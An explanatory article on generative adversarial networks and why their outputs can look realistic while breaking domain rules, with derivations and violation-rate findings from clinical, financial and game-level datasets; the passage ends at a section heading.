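# Constraint checking and consistency in generative adversarial networks

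## What is a generative adversarial network, and what is a constraint on its output?

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a machine-learning method for producing new data that resemble a collection of real data, such as photographs, sound recordings or the rows of a table. It consists of two neural networks, a generator that turns random numbers into an output and a discriminator that estimates the probability that a given example is real rather than generated. The two train against each other, which is called the adversarial objective. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method and compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. In this comparison, each side's progress forces the other to improve, until nobody can tell the fakes from genuine notes.

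The discriminator scores how closely an output resembles the data. Many kinds of data also obey rules, and an output can resemble the data closely while breaking one. *How Realistic Is Your Synthetic Data?* (Stoian, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example. A table of clinical data has one row per patient, with one column for the highest recorded level of haemoglobin (the protein that carries oxygen in the blood) and another for the lowest. The highest must be at least as large as the lowest. Suppose a hospital trains a GAN on such a table to produce artificial rows for researchers. A row with a maximum of 13.5 grams per decilitre and a minimum of 12.1 is possible. A row with a maximum of 11.8 and a minimum of 12.6 is impossible, although either number alone would look ordinary.

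### How the two networks train

For each artificial row, the generator takes a noise vector, which is a list of random numbers drawn from a fixed distribution such as the bell curve, and uses it to compute every column (age, diagnosis and both haemoglobin values). Before training, the result is nonsense. The training procedure of Goodfellow and colleagues alternates between two steps.

1. The discriminator's step. The program draws a batch of noise vectors, runs them through the generator, and draws an equal number of real rows from the hospital's table. It adjusts the discriminator's weights slightly, so that the scores of real rows rise and those of artificial rows fall.
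2. The generator's step. The program draws fresh noise vectors, holds the discriminator fixed, and works out how a small change in each of the generator's weights would change the scores of the artificial rows. This calculation, backpropagation, runs from the score back through the discriminator to the numbers in the row, and from there into the generator. The weights then move in the direction that raises the scores.

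No real record ever enters the generator. All its information about haemoglobin arrives as a gradient through the discriminator.

The training procedure allows several discriminator steps for each generator step, but Goodfellow and colleagues used one, which takes the least computation. Fully training the discriminator before each generator step would take too much computation and would make it overfit a finite dataset. But if the generator trains too long without updates to the discriminator, it can map many different noise vectors to the same output, a failure now called mode collapse.

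After training, a GAN produces a finished row in a single pass through the generator. It has no explicit formula for the probability of a given output, which Goodfellow and colleagues list among the method's disadvantages. A user of an ordinary GAN therefore has to estimate how likely it is to produce an impossible pair of haemoglobin values by generating many rows and counting how often one appears.

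### The value function

One expression covers both steps:

$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}(x)}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z(z)}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

Here $G$ is the generator and $D$ is the discriminator. A real row $x$ is drawn from the distribution $p_{\text{data}}$, and a noise vector $z$ is drawn from a fixed distribution $p_z$. The generator computes the artificial row $G(z)$ from $z$. $D(x)$ and $D(G(z))$ are the discriminator's scores for a real and an artificial row, each between 0 and 1. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over draws from the distribution in its subscript, and log is the natural logarithm. Training the discriminator pushes the resulting number, $V$, up (max), and training the generator pushes it down (min).

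If real rows score 0.9 and artificial rows score 0.2, $V$ is log 0.9 + log 0.8, or about −0.33. If the generator improves until its rows score 0.6, the second term becomes log 0.4 and $V$ drops to about −1.02. In the ideal case, the generator eventually reproduces the data distribution exactly, but Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) cautions that the convergence proof relies on convexity, which is absent when training adjusts a network's weights.

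No term in the expression refers to the haemoglobin rule or any other rule. The rule can affect training only if the discriminator learns from examples that real rows never have a maximum below the minimum.

Practitioners usually change the second term. Early in training, the discriminator confidently rejects artificial rows, and log(1 − D(G(z))) becomes nearly flat. When D(G(z)) is 0.01, the slope with respect to the discriminator's raw output (the number before conversion to a probability) has a magnitude of only 0.01, so the generator's weights barely change. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested maximising log D(G(z)) instead, which has a slope of 0.99 at the same point and does not change the game's equilibrium.

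*Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) replaces the discriminator with a "critic", which returns an unbounded score instead of a probability. Training keeps the critic's slope within a fixed limit, so that the gap between its average scores on real and artificial data approximates the Wasserstein distance, which is the least effort needed to move one distribution's probability mass onto the other. This distance shrinks smoothly as the artificial data approach the real data, even where the two do not overlap, so the generator still receives a usable gradient in cases where the original objective gives none. The change affects how training measures the distance between the two distributions, but it adds no rule about either. Mode collapse can still occur, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning.

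### What counts as a constraint

*Improved Constrained Generation by Bridging Pretrained Generative Models* (2026) defines an output as valid only if it lies in an allowed set of the possible outputs. A constraint is a rule that specifies such a set. In the experiments of Stoian and colleagues, each rule is a linear inequality, which requires a sum of the columns with fixed weights, plus a constant, to be at least zero (or above zero, for strict rules). For haemoglobin, the weights are +1 on the maximum and −1 on the minimum, and the constant is zero. The total is the margin, which is 1.4 for the possible row above and −0.8 for the impossible one. A margin of zero is allowed because a patient with a single blood test has the same maximum and minimum. The real tables in the experiments had up to 31 rules each, some involving 17 columns, and a row is valid only if it satisfies all of them.

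A constraint can be soft or hard, depending on how the developer applies it rather than on its content. To impose the haemoglobin rule softly, the developer adds a penalty to the generator's objective, such as the average amount by which the minimum exceeds the maximum. This makes violations rarer, but any row may still break the rule, and Stoian and colleagues object to penalty methods in general for this reason. Their own method imposes hard constraints with a final network layer that compares the two values and, if they are in the wrong order, moves one to the nearest value the rule allows. For example, a maximum of 11.8 and a minimum of 12.6 might both leave the layer as 12.6. The corrected row always satisfies the rule, though it may still be odd.

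*Primal-Dual Flow Matching for Sample-Wise Constrained Generation* (2026) distinguishes sample-wise constraints, which each output must satisfy, from distributional constraints, which only the whole distribution can satisfy. The haemoglobin rule is sample-wise. A fairness quota is distributional. If the hospital requires that half of its artificial patients be women, no individual row can meet or breach that requirement. The quota has to be tested on a sample, so the result carries sampling error. Even if the generator meets the quota exactly, the share of women in a batch of 1,000 rows typically differs from half by about 1.6 percentage points.

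Constraints also differ in what a developer can use to express them. Short formulas like the haemoglobin rule are the easiest case, though some formulas are awkward. An equality, such as a total that must match the sum of its parts, allows only a tiny fraction of possible outputs. In tests on generators other than GANs, *Deep Generative Models with Hard Linear Equality Constraints* (2025) found that standard models always failed to learn rules of this type from data. A formula with an "or" in it can split the allowed set into separate pieces. For example, the volume of a transfusion must be either zero or at least some minimum dose. *Beyond the convexity assumption* (Stoian and Giunchiglia, 2025) extended the correcting layer to rules of this kind.

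Other rules are easy to test but impractical to write out. In *Efficient Generation of Structured Objects with Constrained Adversarial Networks*, Di Liello, Ardino and colleagues (2020) trained GANs to design levels for the video game *Super Mario Bros*. The player must be able to get from the start of a level to the goal. A path-finding program can check this for any given level, but a logical formula that covers every possible route can grow too large even for use in training. One level from their ordinary GAN looked like part of the game but was unplayable because it opened with too big a jump.

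There are also rules that nobody can state. The June 2026 review *Generative AI and Language Models in Human Genetics and Health* warns that generators of artificial health records may fail to preserve the relationships among diagnoses, medications, laboratory values and outcomes. No complete list of these relationships exists, so any checker has to learn them from real records in which they hold. Its task is then similar to the discriminator's, and it may well miss the same errors.

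### Checking, enforcing, and consistency with an input

Checking a constraint means detecting outputs that violate it. A checker for the haemoglobin rule is one line of code that compares two numbers. Running such checks on a large batch gives the violation rate, the share of outputs that break at least one constraint. Stoian and colleagues measured this for TableGAN, a GAN for tabular data, on a clinical dataset called WiDS, and found a violation rate of 96.4%. Checking does not change the generator, so preventing violations requires a separate step, called enforcement. With the correcting layer in place, the rate was zero.

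The simplest way to enforce a constraint with a checker is to discard every output that fails. Di Liello and colleagues mention this as a backstop for their generator, which produces valid outputs with high probability. Discarding is wasteful when a generator rarely produces valid outputs. At a violation rate of 96.4%, the hospital would have to generate about 28 rows for each one it kept. Repair takes less computation. Stoian and colleagues also attached their layer to finished generators without retraining them, which suits a company that can run a model but cannot alter it. Enforcement during training needs a graded signal such as the margin, which distinguishes a near miss from a gross error, because a yes or no doesn't show how to adjust the generator's weights.

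So far each rule has concerned only the output, but many GANs also take an input that the output has to match. The GANs pix2pix and CycleGAN do image translation, which turns one picture into another, such as an aerial photograph into a street map. The map can show a road that isn't in the photograph, even if all its roads join up correctly. Similarly, if a researcher asks for a hospital record of a patient with severe anaemia and the generator returns a row with a minimum haemoglobin of 14.0 and a maximum of 15.2, the row satisfies the haemoglobin rule but doesn't match the request. Checking for this kind of error requires the input as well as the output. Newer image generators make similar errors. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey of the field, describes models that receive a layout with a red hat in one box and a blue scarf in another, and give the scarf the hat's colour.

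### Where GANs are in use

GANs no longer lead in image generation. *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how diffusion models, which start from pure noise and remove it in many small steps, took over high-quality synthesis. Training a diffusion model is a stable regression problem, and the trained model covers the variety of the data without severe mode collapse and accepts conditions such as a text prompt more flexibly than a GAN. But diffusion models are slower, because the original needed 1,000 steps per image and later samplers need tens, while a GAN needs one pass.

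GANs remain in industrial use because they generate an image in a single pass and give fine control over its features, according to *Visual Generation in the New Era*. Developers also commonly compress slow diffusion models into fast GANs, as *Self-Distilling Generative Adversarial Networks* (2026) reports. But the speed advantage is shrinking. *Time-Aware One Step Diffusion Network for Real-World Image Super-Resolution* (2025) presents a diffusion model that sharpens low-resolution photographs in one step and scores well above three GAN-based methods. These scores rate how good an image looks without comparing it to a true original, so they reward realism but don't measure whether the added detail is correct.

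Castagno, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Translation readiness of model-based synthetic tabular data in healthcare*, reviewed 37 studies from 2019 to 2025 that generated tables of artificial patient data for a clinical purpose, and GANs were the predominant method. Most of the studies used the artificial rows to enlarge a training set, often to give a predictive model more cases of a rare outcome. One team produced 1,002 artificial leukaemia patients with a Wasserstein GAN whose training penalises the critic when its slope departs from 1, which *Image Modeling* (2026) describes as a standard technique. Thirty-four of the 37 studies validated their results only internally, and six reported an explicit fairness evaluation. For records that follow a patient over time, a systematic review of December 2025, *Synthetic data generation methods for longitudinal and time series health data*,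 also places GANs among the most widely used deep-learning methods, and lists temporal inconsistency as one of their weaknesses.

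## Does adversarial training reward realism over consistency?

A GAN's value function contains no rules, but in the ideal case the GAN still never produces an impossible row, because the real table has none. The ideal case requires clean data, networks of unlimited capacity and training that reaches the exact optimum. Adversarial training produces realistic outputs whether or not they are valid when any of these conditions fails, and in practice none fully holds.

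### The ideal case

Hold the generator fixed, and let $p_g$ be the distribution of its outputs. As an integral over all possible rows, the value function is

$$V(D,G) = \int \big[\, p_{\text{data}}(x)\log D(x) + p_g(x)\log(1 - D(x)) \,\big]\, dx$$

With unlimited capacity, the discriminator's score for one row places no limit on its score for any other, so the calculation can treat each row separately. For a single row, let $a$ stand for $p_{\text{data}}(x)$, $b$ for $p_g(x)$ and $y$ for the score. The bracket becomes $a\log y + b\log(1-y)$. Its slope with respect to $y$ is $a/y - b/(1-y)$, which reaches zero at $y = a/(a+b)$. Goodfellow and colleagues derived the optimal discriminator from this maximum:

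$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)}$$

If a kind of row is three times as common in the hospital's table as among the artificial rows, its score is 0.75. A row with a maximum below its minimum never occurs in a clean table, so $p_{\text{data}}$ and the score are both zero for that row.

Substituting $D^*$ into $V$ gives the quantity that the generator minimises. Let $m = (p_{\text{data}} + p_g)/2$ be the even mixture of the two distributions. Then $D^*$ equals $p_{\text{data}}/2m$, and $1 - D^*$ equals $p_g/2m$. Each logarithm contributes −log 2, and the remainder is a pair of Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergences. The KL divergence of $p$ from $m$ is the average of $\log(p(x)/m(x))$ over draws from $p$, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The result is

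$$\max_D V(D,G) = -\log 4 + \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,m) + \mathrm{KL}(p_g\,\|\,m) = -\log 4 + 2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p_{\text{data}}, p_g)$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is the mean of the two KL terms. It ranges from zero for identical distributions to log 2, about 0.693 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), for distributions that do not overlap. Its square root is a distance in the mathematical sense, as *Some Theoretical Properties of GANs* (2018) notes.

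When the discriminator is optimal, the generator can lower $V$ only by bringing its distribution closer to that of the data. $V$ reaches its minimum of −log 4 (about −1.386) only when $p_g$ equals $p_{\text{data}}$. Both distributions then give the same probability to any set of rows, so if the data are clean, the generator gives impossible rows zero probability. This argument doesn't depend on any particular rule, so it also applies to the unwritten relationships among diagnoses, medications and laboratory values.

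The proof relies on strongly idealised assumptions. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) says the Jensen-Shannon interpretation holds only when the discriminator is optimal. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* calls this version of the game mainly of theoretical interest. Goodfellow and colleagues also acknowledged that a real generator can represent only a limited family of distributions. They relied on the good track record of neural networks rather than a guarantee.

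### What a rare violation costs

Falling slightly short of the optimum can leave some violations in place, because a few of them add little to the divergence. Suppose a share $e$ of the generator's rows is impossible and the rest match the data exactly. From the definition,

$$\mathrm{JSD} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\, e\log 2 + (1-e)\log(1-e) - (2-e)\log\!\big(1 - \tfrac{e}{2}\big) \Big]$$

The figures below are plain arithmetic from this formula, with no experiment behind them.

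| Share of impossible rows | Divergence (nats) | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.00035 | 0.05% |
| 1% | 0.0035 | 0.5% |
| 10% | 0.036 | 5% |
| 50% | 0.216 | 31% |
| 100% | 0.693 | 100% |

For small shares, the penalty is about 0.35 times $e$. This is a minimum, because errors among the valid rows can only add to it.

An error that breaks no rule can easily add more to the divergence than one that does. Suppose half the real patients are women, and a generator makes 60% of its patients women but gets everything else right. Its divergence is 0.0051, higher than that of a generator with the correct proportion and 1% impossible rows. The generator with impossible patients is better by the measure that training minimises. But the divergence caused by a wrong proportion shrinks with the square of the error, so a table with 51% women has a divergence of only 0.00005, about a seventieth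 of that caused by 1% impossible rows. Violations therefore make up a growing part of the remaining divergence as a generator approaches the optimum.

Impossible rows are also slow to correct because training estimates the value function from small batches. If 1% of rows are impossible, 53% of batches of 64 contain none. Even when one does appear, the ideal discriminator scores it zero regardless of the size of the error, so there is no gradient to move the row back. The smoother critic of a Wasserstein GAN does supply a gradient, but the penalty then also depends on how far the row is from a valid one, so a row that barely breaks a constraint adds almost nothing to it.

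A small training penalty cannot explain the highest violation rates, however. If no real row in the WiDS table violates the constraints, the 96.4% violation rate that Stoian and colleagues measured for TableGAN implies a divergence of at least 0.61, close to the maximum. An optimal discriminator would then have distinguished almost all of the generated rows from real ones, so the problem must have been more than a small remaining error.

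### When the data break the rule

Real tables contain mistakes. Suppose a clerk has swapped the maximum and minimum in 2% of the hospital's rows. The ideal generator matches the table, so it swaps them in 2% of its own rows. Di Liello and colleagues, who call GANs "by design incapable of handling invalid examples", prove the general version as their Corollary 1. Under the ideal assumptions, if the training examples come from a corrupted distribution that is inconsistent with a constraint, the GAN gives some probability to invalid objects. More data and better training make it reproduce the errors more accurately. A generator that left them out would have a divergence of 0.007 from the table, so the training objective would penalize its cleaner output.

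*Noise Robust Generative Adversarial Networks* (Kaneko and Harada, 2019) trained standard GANs on photographs with artificial noise, and the GANs reproduced the noise along with the pictures. The paper's own method trains a second generator for the noise and passes the sum of picture and noise to the discriminator. The adversarial objective alone does not ensure that each generator produces its intended part, because any division with the right sum scores equally well. Kaneko and Harada therefore had to add an assumption about the noise to separate it from the picture. One variant assumes that the noise remains equally plausible after a rotation or a swap of the colour channels, whereas the picture does not.

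When a rule can be stated, an easier remedy is to check the table before training and delete the rows that break it. *Distribution Learning with Valid Outputs Beyond the Worst-Case* (Rittler and Chaudhuri, 2024) describes this as the standard procedure. It works for the haemoglobin rule because a swapped pair is easy to spot and most rows are valid.

Many ethical rules cannot be enforced by deleting the training rows that break them. Suppose the hospital's doctors gave iron infusions to anaemic women less often than to equally anaemic men. Each row is an accurate record, so there is nothing to delete. A generator at the optimum reproduces the gap, and narrowing it would help the discriminator tell artificial rows from real ones. Privacy is a starker case. A hospital may require that no artificial row reproduce an actual patient's record, but every row in the training table is such a record.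 The discriminator must give an exact copy the same score as the original, so training never discourages copying as such, and a rule of this kind has to come from outside the data.

### When there are too few examples

The ideal case assumes unlimited real rows as well as an unlimited discriminator. With a finite table, an unlimited discriminator could memorise the real rows and reject everything else, including new rows that are possible. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) formalised this in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* by comparing a bell-curve distribution in many dimensions with a finite sample drawn from it. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two is log 2, the maximum, however large the sample, because a finite set of points occupies none of the volume over which a continuous distribution spreads.

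A generator that only replays the training rows is therefore as far from the true distribution as possible by this measure, but it never breaks a rule if the data are clean. A generator with 1% impossible rows and no other fault has a divergence of only 0.0035, even though it breaks rules more often. Hanneke, Kamath and colleagues (2018) also note in *Actively Avoiding Nonsense in Generative Models* that returning random training examples always gives valid output, but they dismiss this approach as overfitting.

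A useful discriminator has to generalise from the rows in the table to the rule behind them. *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) calls a discriminator trained on a finite dataset an "empirical discriminator", and estimates how well it generalises by comparing its performance on training data and held-out data.

The number of examples needed to learn a rule depends on the rule. Di Liello and colleagues use the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension to argue that the number can be impossibly large for a non-trivial constraint. The VC dimension of a family of rules is the size of the largest set of examples for which every possible labelling as valid or invalid matches some rule in the family. When it is large, many rules can still fit the data even after many examples. The longest rules in the experiments of Stoian and colleagues are linear inequalities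 over 17 columns, which have a VC dimension of only 18. For arbitrary logical rules over yes-or-no columns, the VC dimension doubles with each added column and passes a million at 20 columns. Di Liello and colleagues conclude that even moderately large datasets are not enough to learn the rules of chemical validity or of reachability in a graph, the kind of rule that makes a *Super Mario Bros.* level playable.

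Rittler and Chaudhuri reach a more hopeful result for a different kind of training. Their learner chooses from a finite list of candidate distributions by minimising the log-loss, which is high when a model assigns low probability to real examples. If the list includes the true distribution and the data are clean, the number of examples needed to keep the violation rate below a tolerance grows in proportion to one over the tolerance. Halving the tolerance therefore takes about twice as many examples, while a cruder analysis would have suggested many more. This is because a model that assigns probability to impossible rows has less left for real ones, which raises its loss.

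The two results are compatible. The required number of examples also grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. If the list needs one candidate for every possible rule over 20 yes-or-no columns, that logarithm is about 727,000. Learning an arbitrary rule therefore takes far more examples than learning a simple one. The guarantee also doesn't apply directly to GANs, because the log-loss requires an explicit probability for each example, which a GAN doesn't provide.

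### When the generator cannot match the data

Rittler and Chaudhuri's guarantee assumes that the true distribution is among the candidates. Hanneke and colleagues studied what happens when it is not. In one of their illustrations, the data fill an irregular region of the plane, but the model can only spread its outputs evenly over a rectangle. If the model uses the smallest rectangle that contains all the data, it will also generate points in a large empty area. If it uses a smaller rectangle inside the region, it generates only valid points but misses part of the data. Which rectangle is better depends on whether the empty area is forbidden or merely unobserved, and that cannot be determined from real examples.

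In their simplest example, the data consist entirely of zeros. Every available model outputs zero half the time and otherwise some other number, a different one for each model, and only one of those numbers is valid. Collecting more zeros doesn't help the learner find the valid number, so it has to check the candidates one by one with an oracle, a person or program that can label an output as invalid. The difficulty comes from the restriction on the models, since a model that always outputs zero would solve the problem. Hanneke and colleagues count GANs among the methods subject to these limits because a GAN also learns from positive examples alone. The discriminator does label generated rows as fake, but it does so whether or not the rows are possible.

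A neural network is a restricted model in this sense. For example, a rule might require a transfusion volume to be either zero or at least a minimum dose. A standard generator is continuous, so a small change in its noise vector makes a small change in the row. If one noise vector leads to a volume of zero and another to 300 millilitres, then moving gradually from one vector to the other produces every volume in between, including the forbidden ones above zero but below the minimum. Training can make this transition so steep that few rows land in the forbidden gap, but however good the discriminator is, training can't reduce their share to zero without a further step, such as rounding.

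### When the discriminator is too weak

Discriminators in practice have a limited number of weights. To analyse them, Arora and colleagues defined the neural net distance. In its simplest form, this is the largest difference between average scores on real and artificial data that any discriminator of a given size can achieve. A generator that brings this distance to zero wins the game against discriminators of that size, whatever the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Limiting the discriminator's size also helps because a moderate sample, roughly proportional to the number of weights, is then enough to estimate the distance accurately, so success on the training data carries over to new data.

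The drawback is that the distance can be tiny even between very different distributions. A discriminator with $p$ weights cannot reliably distinguish the data from a distribution with only about $p/\varepsilon^2$ distinct outputs, where $\varepsilon$ is the difference in scores that counts as negligible. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that a small distance can mean either a close match or discriminators too weak to find the mismatch. According to Arora and colleagues, adding training examples does not solve this problem because the limit comes from the discriminator's size.

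This theorem is evidence that generators lose variety, not that they break rules, because the small set of outputs in the proof consists of real examples, which are valid. The consequence for rules depends on whether the family of discriminators includes a test for them. Suppose one discriminator scores every valid row 1 and every invalid row 0. If the real data is clean, the difference between its average scores on real and generated rows equals the generator's violation rate, so a small neural net distance implies a low violation rate. If no discriminator in the family resembles this test, a small distance doesn't guarantee a low violation rate.

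A critic whose score is a weighted sum of the columns can miss rows that break a constraint. Suppose a table has two yes-or-no columns, "first admission" and "readmission", exactly one of which must be yes, and half the real patients fall into each group. If a generator gives half its patients a yes in both columns and the other half a no in both, every row is invalid, but each column still contains 50% yes, as in the real table. The critic's average score is then the same on real and artificial rows for every choice of weights, so the generator receives no signal that anything is wrong. A critic with one hidden layer can detect the invalid combinations.

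Larger discriminators catch more, but Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs*, argue that some structure goes undetected by every discriminator of practical size. They rely on a standard cryptographic assumption that some simple functions can stretch a short random string into a longer one that no efficient program can distinguish from a truly random string. From such a function they build a generator with only a few layers. Its output is far from the target in Wasserstein distance, yet no discriminator of polynomial size (one whose size grows no faster than a fixed power of the data's dimension) can tell the two apart. They also tested the construction with a candidate function, and a discriminator trained by the usual methods failed to distinguish its output from uniform random data.

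In that construction, the generator's output has hidden structure that the target lacks. Indistinguishability is symmetric, so for strings of bits, if the real data had the hidden structure instead, a generator of random bits would pass every practical test even though almost none of its outputs had that structure. Hardly any ordinary domain rules are hidden from practical tests in this way. The haemoglobin rule, for example, has a fast test, which can itself serve as a discriminator of modest size. The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee but does not explain why GANs break simple rules.

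Where a suitable discriminator exists, the obstacle is more likely to be training, because small weight adjustments may not reach it. Arora and colleagues similarly caution that backpropagation may not easily find an equilibrium even if one exists. They add that if the visual cortex is comparable to a network of moderate capacity, images can look realistic to people even when the GAN has not learned the true distribution. Visual inspection may therefore miss the same errors as the discriminator.

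### The discriminator as a learned checker

In plain adversarial training, the discriminator already checks constraints to some extent, even if nobody has written them down. If real rows always obey a rule, any row that breaks it must be generated, so a discriminator that detects violations is better at telling the two apart. This explains why GANs learn a great deal of structure that no programmer specified.

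Adversarial training works best for a rule that all the real data obey, that a network of the discriminator's size can compute, and that the generator breaks often. The discriminator learns from the generator's current mistakes, so as training succeeds and mistakes become rare, it has fewer violations to learn from. It can also miss very small violations, even when they are common. A discriminator can learn an inequality between two columns if the violations are large and frequent. Reachability in a game level is much harder to learn, because it can depend on a single tile anywhere along the route.

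The discriminator also combines everything about a row into one score. If the discriminator is imperfect, plausible values in thirty columns can outweigh an impossible pair in two others. Di Liello and colleagues start their method from a discriminator that prevents this. It multiplies the learned score by a fixed test that equals 1 for a valid object and 0 for an invalid one, so an invalid object scores zero however realistic it is.

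A developer also cannot rely on the discriminator to screen outputs after training. At the optimum, it scores 0.5 on every row that the data or the generator can produce, so it does not separate real rows from generated ones. Its scores for all other rows are arbitrary, because the proof by Goodfellow and colleagues leaves the optimal discriminator undefined wherever both distributions are zero. If the table is clean and the generator is perfect, these other rows include all the impossible ones.

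## How do realistic outputs go wrong, and how often?

Rule violations are easiest to count in tables, where a short program can test every row against every rule. Measured violation rates range from 0% to 100% and depend more on the table and its rules than on the kind of generator. Violations in images are harder to count because no short program can tell, for example, whether a dog has the right number of legs. Most of the evidence on images therefore consists of examples and averages rather than violation rates.

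### Violation rates in tables

TableGAN's 96.4% on the WiDS table comes from a larger experiment by Stoian and colleagues, who trained five generators on six tables with 4 to 31 rules each. The figures below are violation rates averaged over five runs.

| Table (number of rules) | WGAN | TableGAN | CTGAN | TVAE | GOGGLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL, phishing websites (8) | 11.1% | 4.9% | 3.1% | 3.0% | 5.9% |
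| WiDS, intensive-care patients (31) | 98.2% | 96.4% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 78.2% |
| LCLD, loans (4) | 100.0% | 6.1% | 11.8% | 3.9% | 13.1% |
| Heloc, credit lines (7) | 57.0% | 45.6% | 41.6% | 55.5% | 47.3% |
| FSP, faulty steel plates (4) | 70.7% | 71.6% | 74.3% | 66.4% | 63.7% |
| News, online articles (5) | 45.6% | 72.6% | 54.3% | 50.3% | 44.8% |

More than half the rows were invalid in 16 of the 30 cases. The same generator's results could vary widely between tables. CTGAN broke rules in 99.9% of its intensive-care rows but only 3.1% of its website rows.

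WGAN is a plain Wasserstein GAN that was not designed for tables. TableGAN includes a classifier that learns how a row's label relates to its other columns, which should make more rows semantically correct. CTGAN can generate a row from a particular category, which helps it learn rare categories.

TVAE and GOGGLE have no discriminator. TVAE is a variational autoencoder, which trains one network to compress each real row into a short code and another to rebuild the row from that code. After training, the second network turns random codes into new rows. GOGGLE learns a graph of which columns depend on which, and generates each column from its neighbours in the graph.

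GOGGLE and TVAE did about as badly as the GANs. Averaged over the six tables, the violation rate was 42% for GOGGLE, 47% for TVAE, 48% for CTGAN, 50% for TableGAN and 64% for WGAN. WGAN's average is the highest only because of the loan table. Without that table, the averages are 55% for TVAE, 57% for WGAN and 58% for TableGAN.

The adversarial objective does not seem to be the main cause of violations, since generators without a discriminator do not produce far fewer of them. It seems to matter more that all five generators learn from example rows and are never given the rules. TVAE is an especially useful comparison because it trains on an approximation of the log-loss, the objective for which Rittler and Chaudhuri proved their encouraging result. Its 99.9% violation rate on WiDS suggests that at least one of their conditions failed, most likely the condition that the model can represent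 the true distribution.

The comparison doesn't completely rule out the adversarial objective as a cause of the violations. TVAE has its own weaknesses and could violate the rules at a similar rate for different reasons. Stoian and colleagues also tuned every generator to produce data useful for training other models, so different settings might have given fewer violations. They chose tables with at least three known rules, and such tables may not be typical.

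The generated rows were not very realistic either. Stoian and colleagues trained classifiers to tell them from real rows and scored the classifiers with F1, which combines false alarms and misses and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. Average F1 ranged from 0.87 for TVAE to about 0.95 for WGAN. Separate classifiers could therefore usually tell the GANs' rows from real ones after training, so these GANs had stopped well short of the ideal equilibrium.

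### Why the rates differ so much

A rule is easy to satisfy by accident when real rows stay well away from its boundary, but difficult when many lie exactly on it. The WiDS rules compare 31 separate pairs of columns, such as the highest and lowest haemoglobin. For a patient with a single blood test, the two values are equal, so the row lies exactly on the boundary. A generator that makes a small, independent error in each value will put them in the wrong order about half the time. With seven such pairs, 99.2% of rows will have at least one pair reversed.

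A violation rate near 100% is therefore possible even when every number is nearly correct. We can't tell from the violation rate whether this is the right explanation, because a reversal of 0.01 grams per decilitre counts the same as a reversal of 5. But a generator can produce numbers close to the real ones and still have a Jensen-Shannon divergence near the maximum, as TableGAN must have had on WiDS if the real rows had no violations.

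Longer rules are not always broken more often. The website table has the longest rules, including the one with 17 columns, but the lowest violation rates. The steel-plate table has four rules with two columns each, and every generator broke at least one of them in more than 60% of rows.

The failures were also spread across many rules. On WiDS, four of the five generators broke each of the 31 rules at least once. In all the experiments, though, the average row broke fewer than 30% of its table's rules, so most invalid rows broke only a few.

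More recent evidence shows the same wide range. In *Improving Clinical Validity in Synthetic Electronic Health Record Generation Using Best-of-N Sampling*, Masud and Hasan (2026) trained a Wasserstein GAN on three public medical tables and generated 500 rows for each. With no penalty for breaking rules, the model produced 500 invalid rows for stroke, 3 for diabetes and none for cardiovascular disease. CTGAN produced 226, 14 and 11, respectively.

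The rules help to explain the difference. In the cardiovascular table, systolic blood pressure (the higher number in a reading) must exceed diastolic pressure by more than 10 millimetres of mercury. A typical reading of 120 over 80 has 30 to spare, so a small error rarely breaks the rule. The stroke table has a formatting rule that the "male" and "female" columns must add up to 1, give or take 0.1. A network that outputs 0.6 and 0.2 breaks this rule without making any medical error, so some or all of the 100% may be due to encoding. The result of no invalid rows is also somewhat uncertain, because with a sample of 500 the true rate could be as high as 0.8%.

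### Rules with an "or", and rules about combinations

Stoian and Giunchiglia repeated the measurement with rules that can contain an "or" or an "if". They used the same five generators on five tables, three of them from the earlier study. More than half the rows were invalid in 13 of the 25 combinations of generator and table. On a table of house sales, every row from all five generators was invalid. One rule for that table requires a house in either of two postal areas to cost more than $400,000. Stoian and Giunchiglia also tried to collect valid rows from these generators by discarding invalid ones, but got no usable sample in 24 hours.

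On the house table, a correcting layer that enforces only plain linear inequalities reduced the violation rate to between 3% and 24% for every generator except WGAN. Most of the rows from the other four generators therefore failed because of rules no more complicated than the haemoglobin rule.

Absolute violation rates don't generalize well from one study to another. WGAN's rate on the loan table was 100% in the earlier study and 47.5% in the later one, while GOGGLE's rose from 13.1% to 70.4%. A violation rate describes one trained generator checked against one list of rules, and the two studies used different rules and trained their generators separately.

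In Di Liello and colleagues' unplayable game levels, as in many invalid rows, each part looks ordinary but the combination is impossible. Many combinations of values in a hospital record are also impossible. Yan, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *A Multifaceted benchmarking of synthetic electronic health record generation models*, tested five GANs on records from two American medical centres, with more than 2,500 columns per patient. They measured, among other things, the share of artificial patients with a diagnosis that contradicts their sex, such as a pregnancy code for a man.

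The comparison also included a deliberately crude generator that draws each column separately, at its frequency in the real data. It matched the frequencies of individual diagnoses better than any of the GANs did. But it cannot prevent male records from getting pregnancy codes, and on the data from Vanderbilt University Medical Center it had the worst average for contradictions. The GANs had therefore learned something about which combinations are possible, without being given rules for them. A quality check that looks at one column at a time would still have rated the crude generator above the GANs.

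### Wrong counts and impossible anatomy

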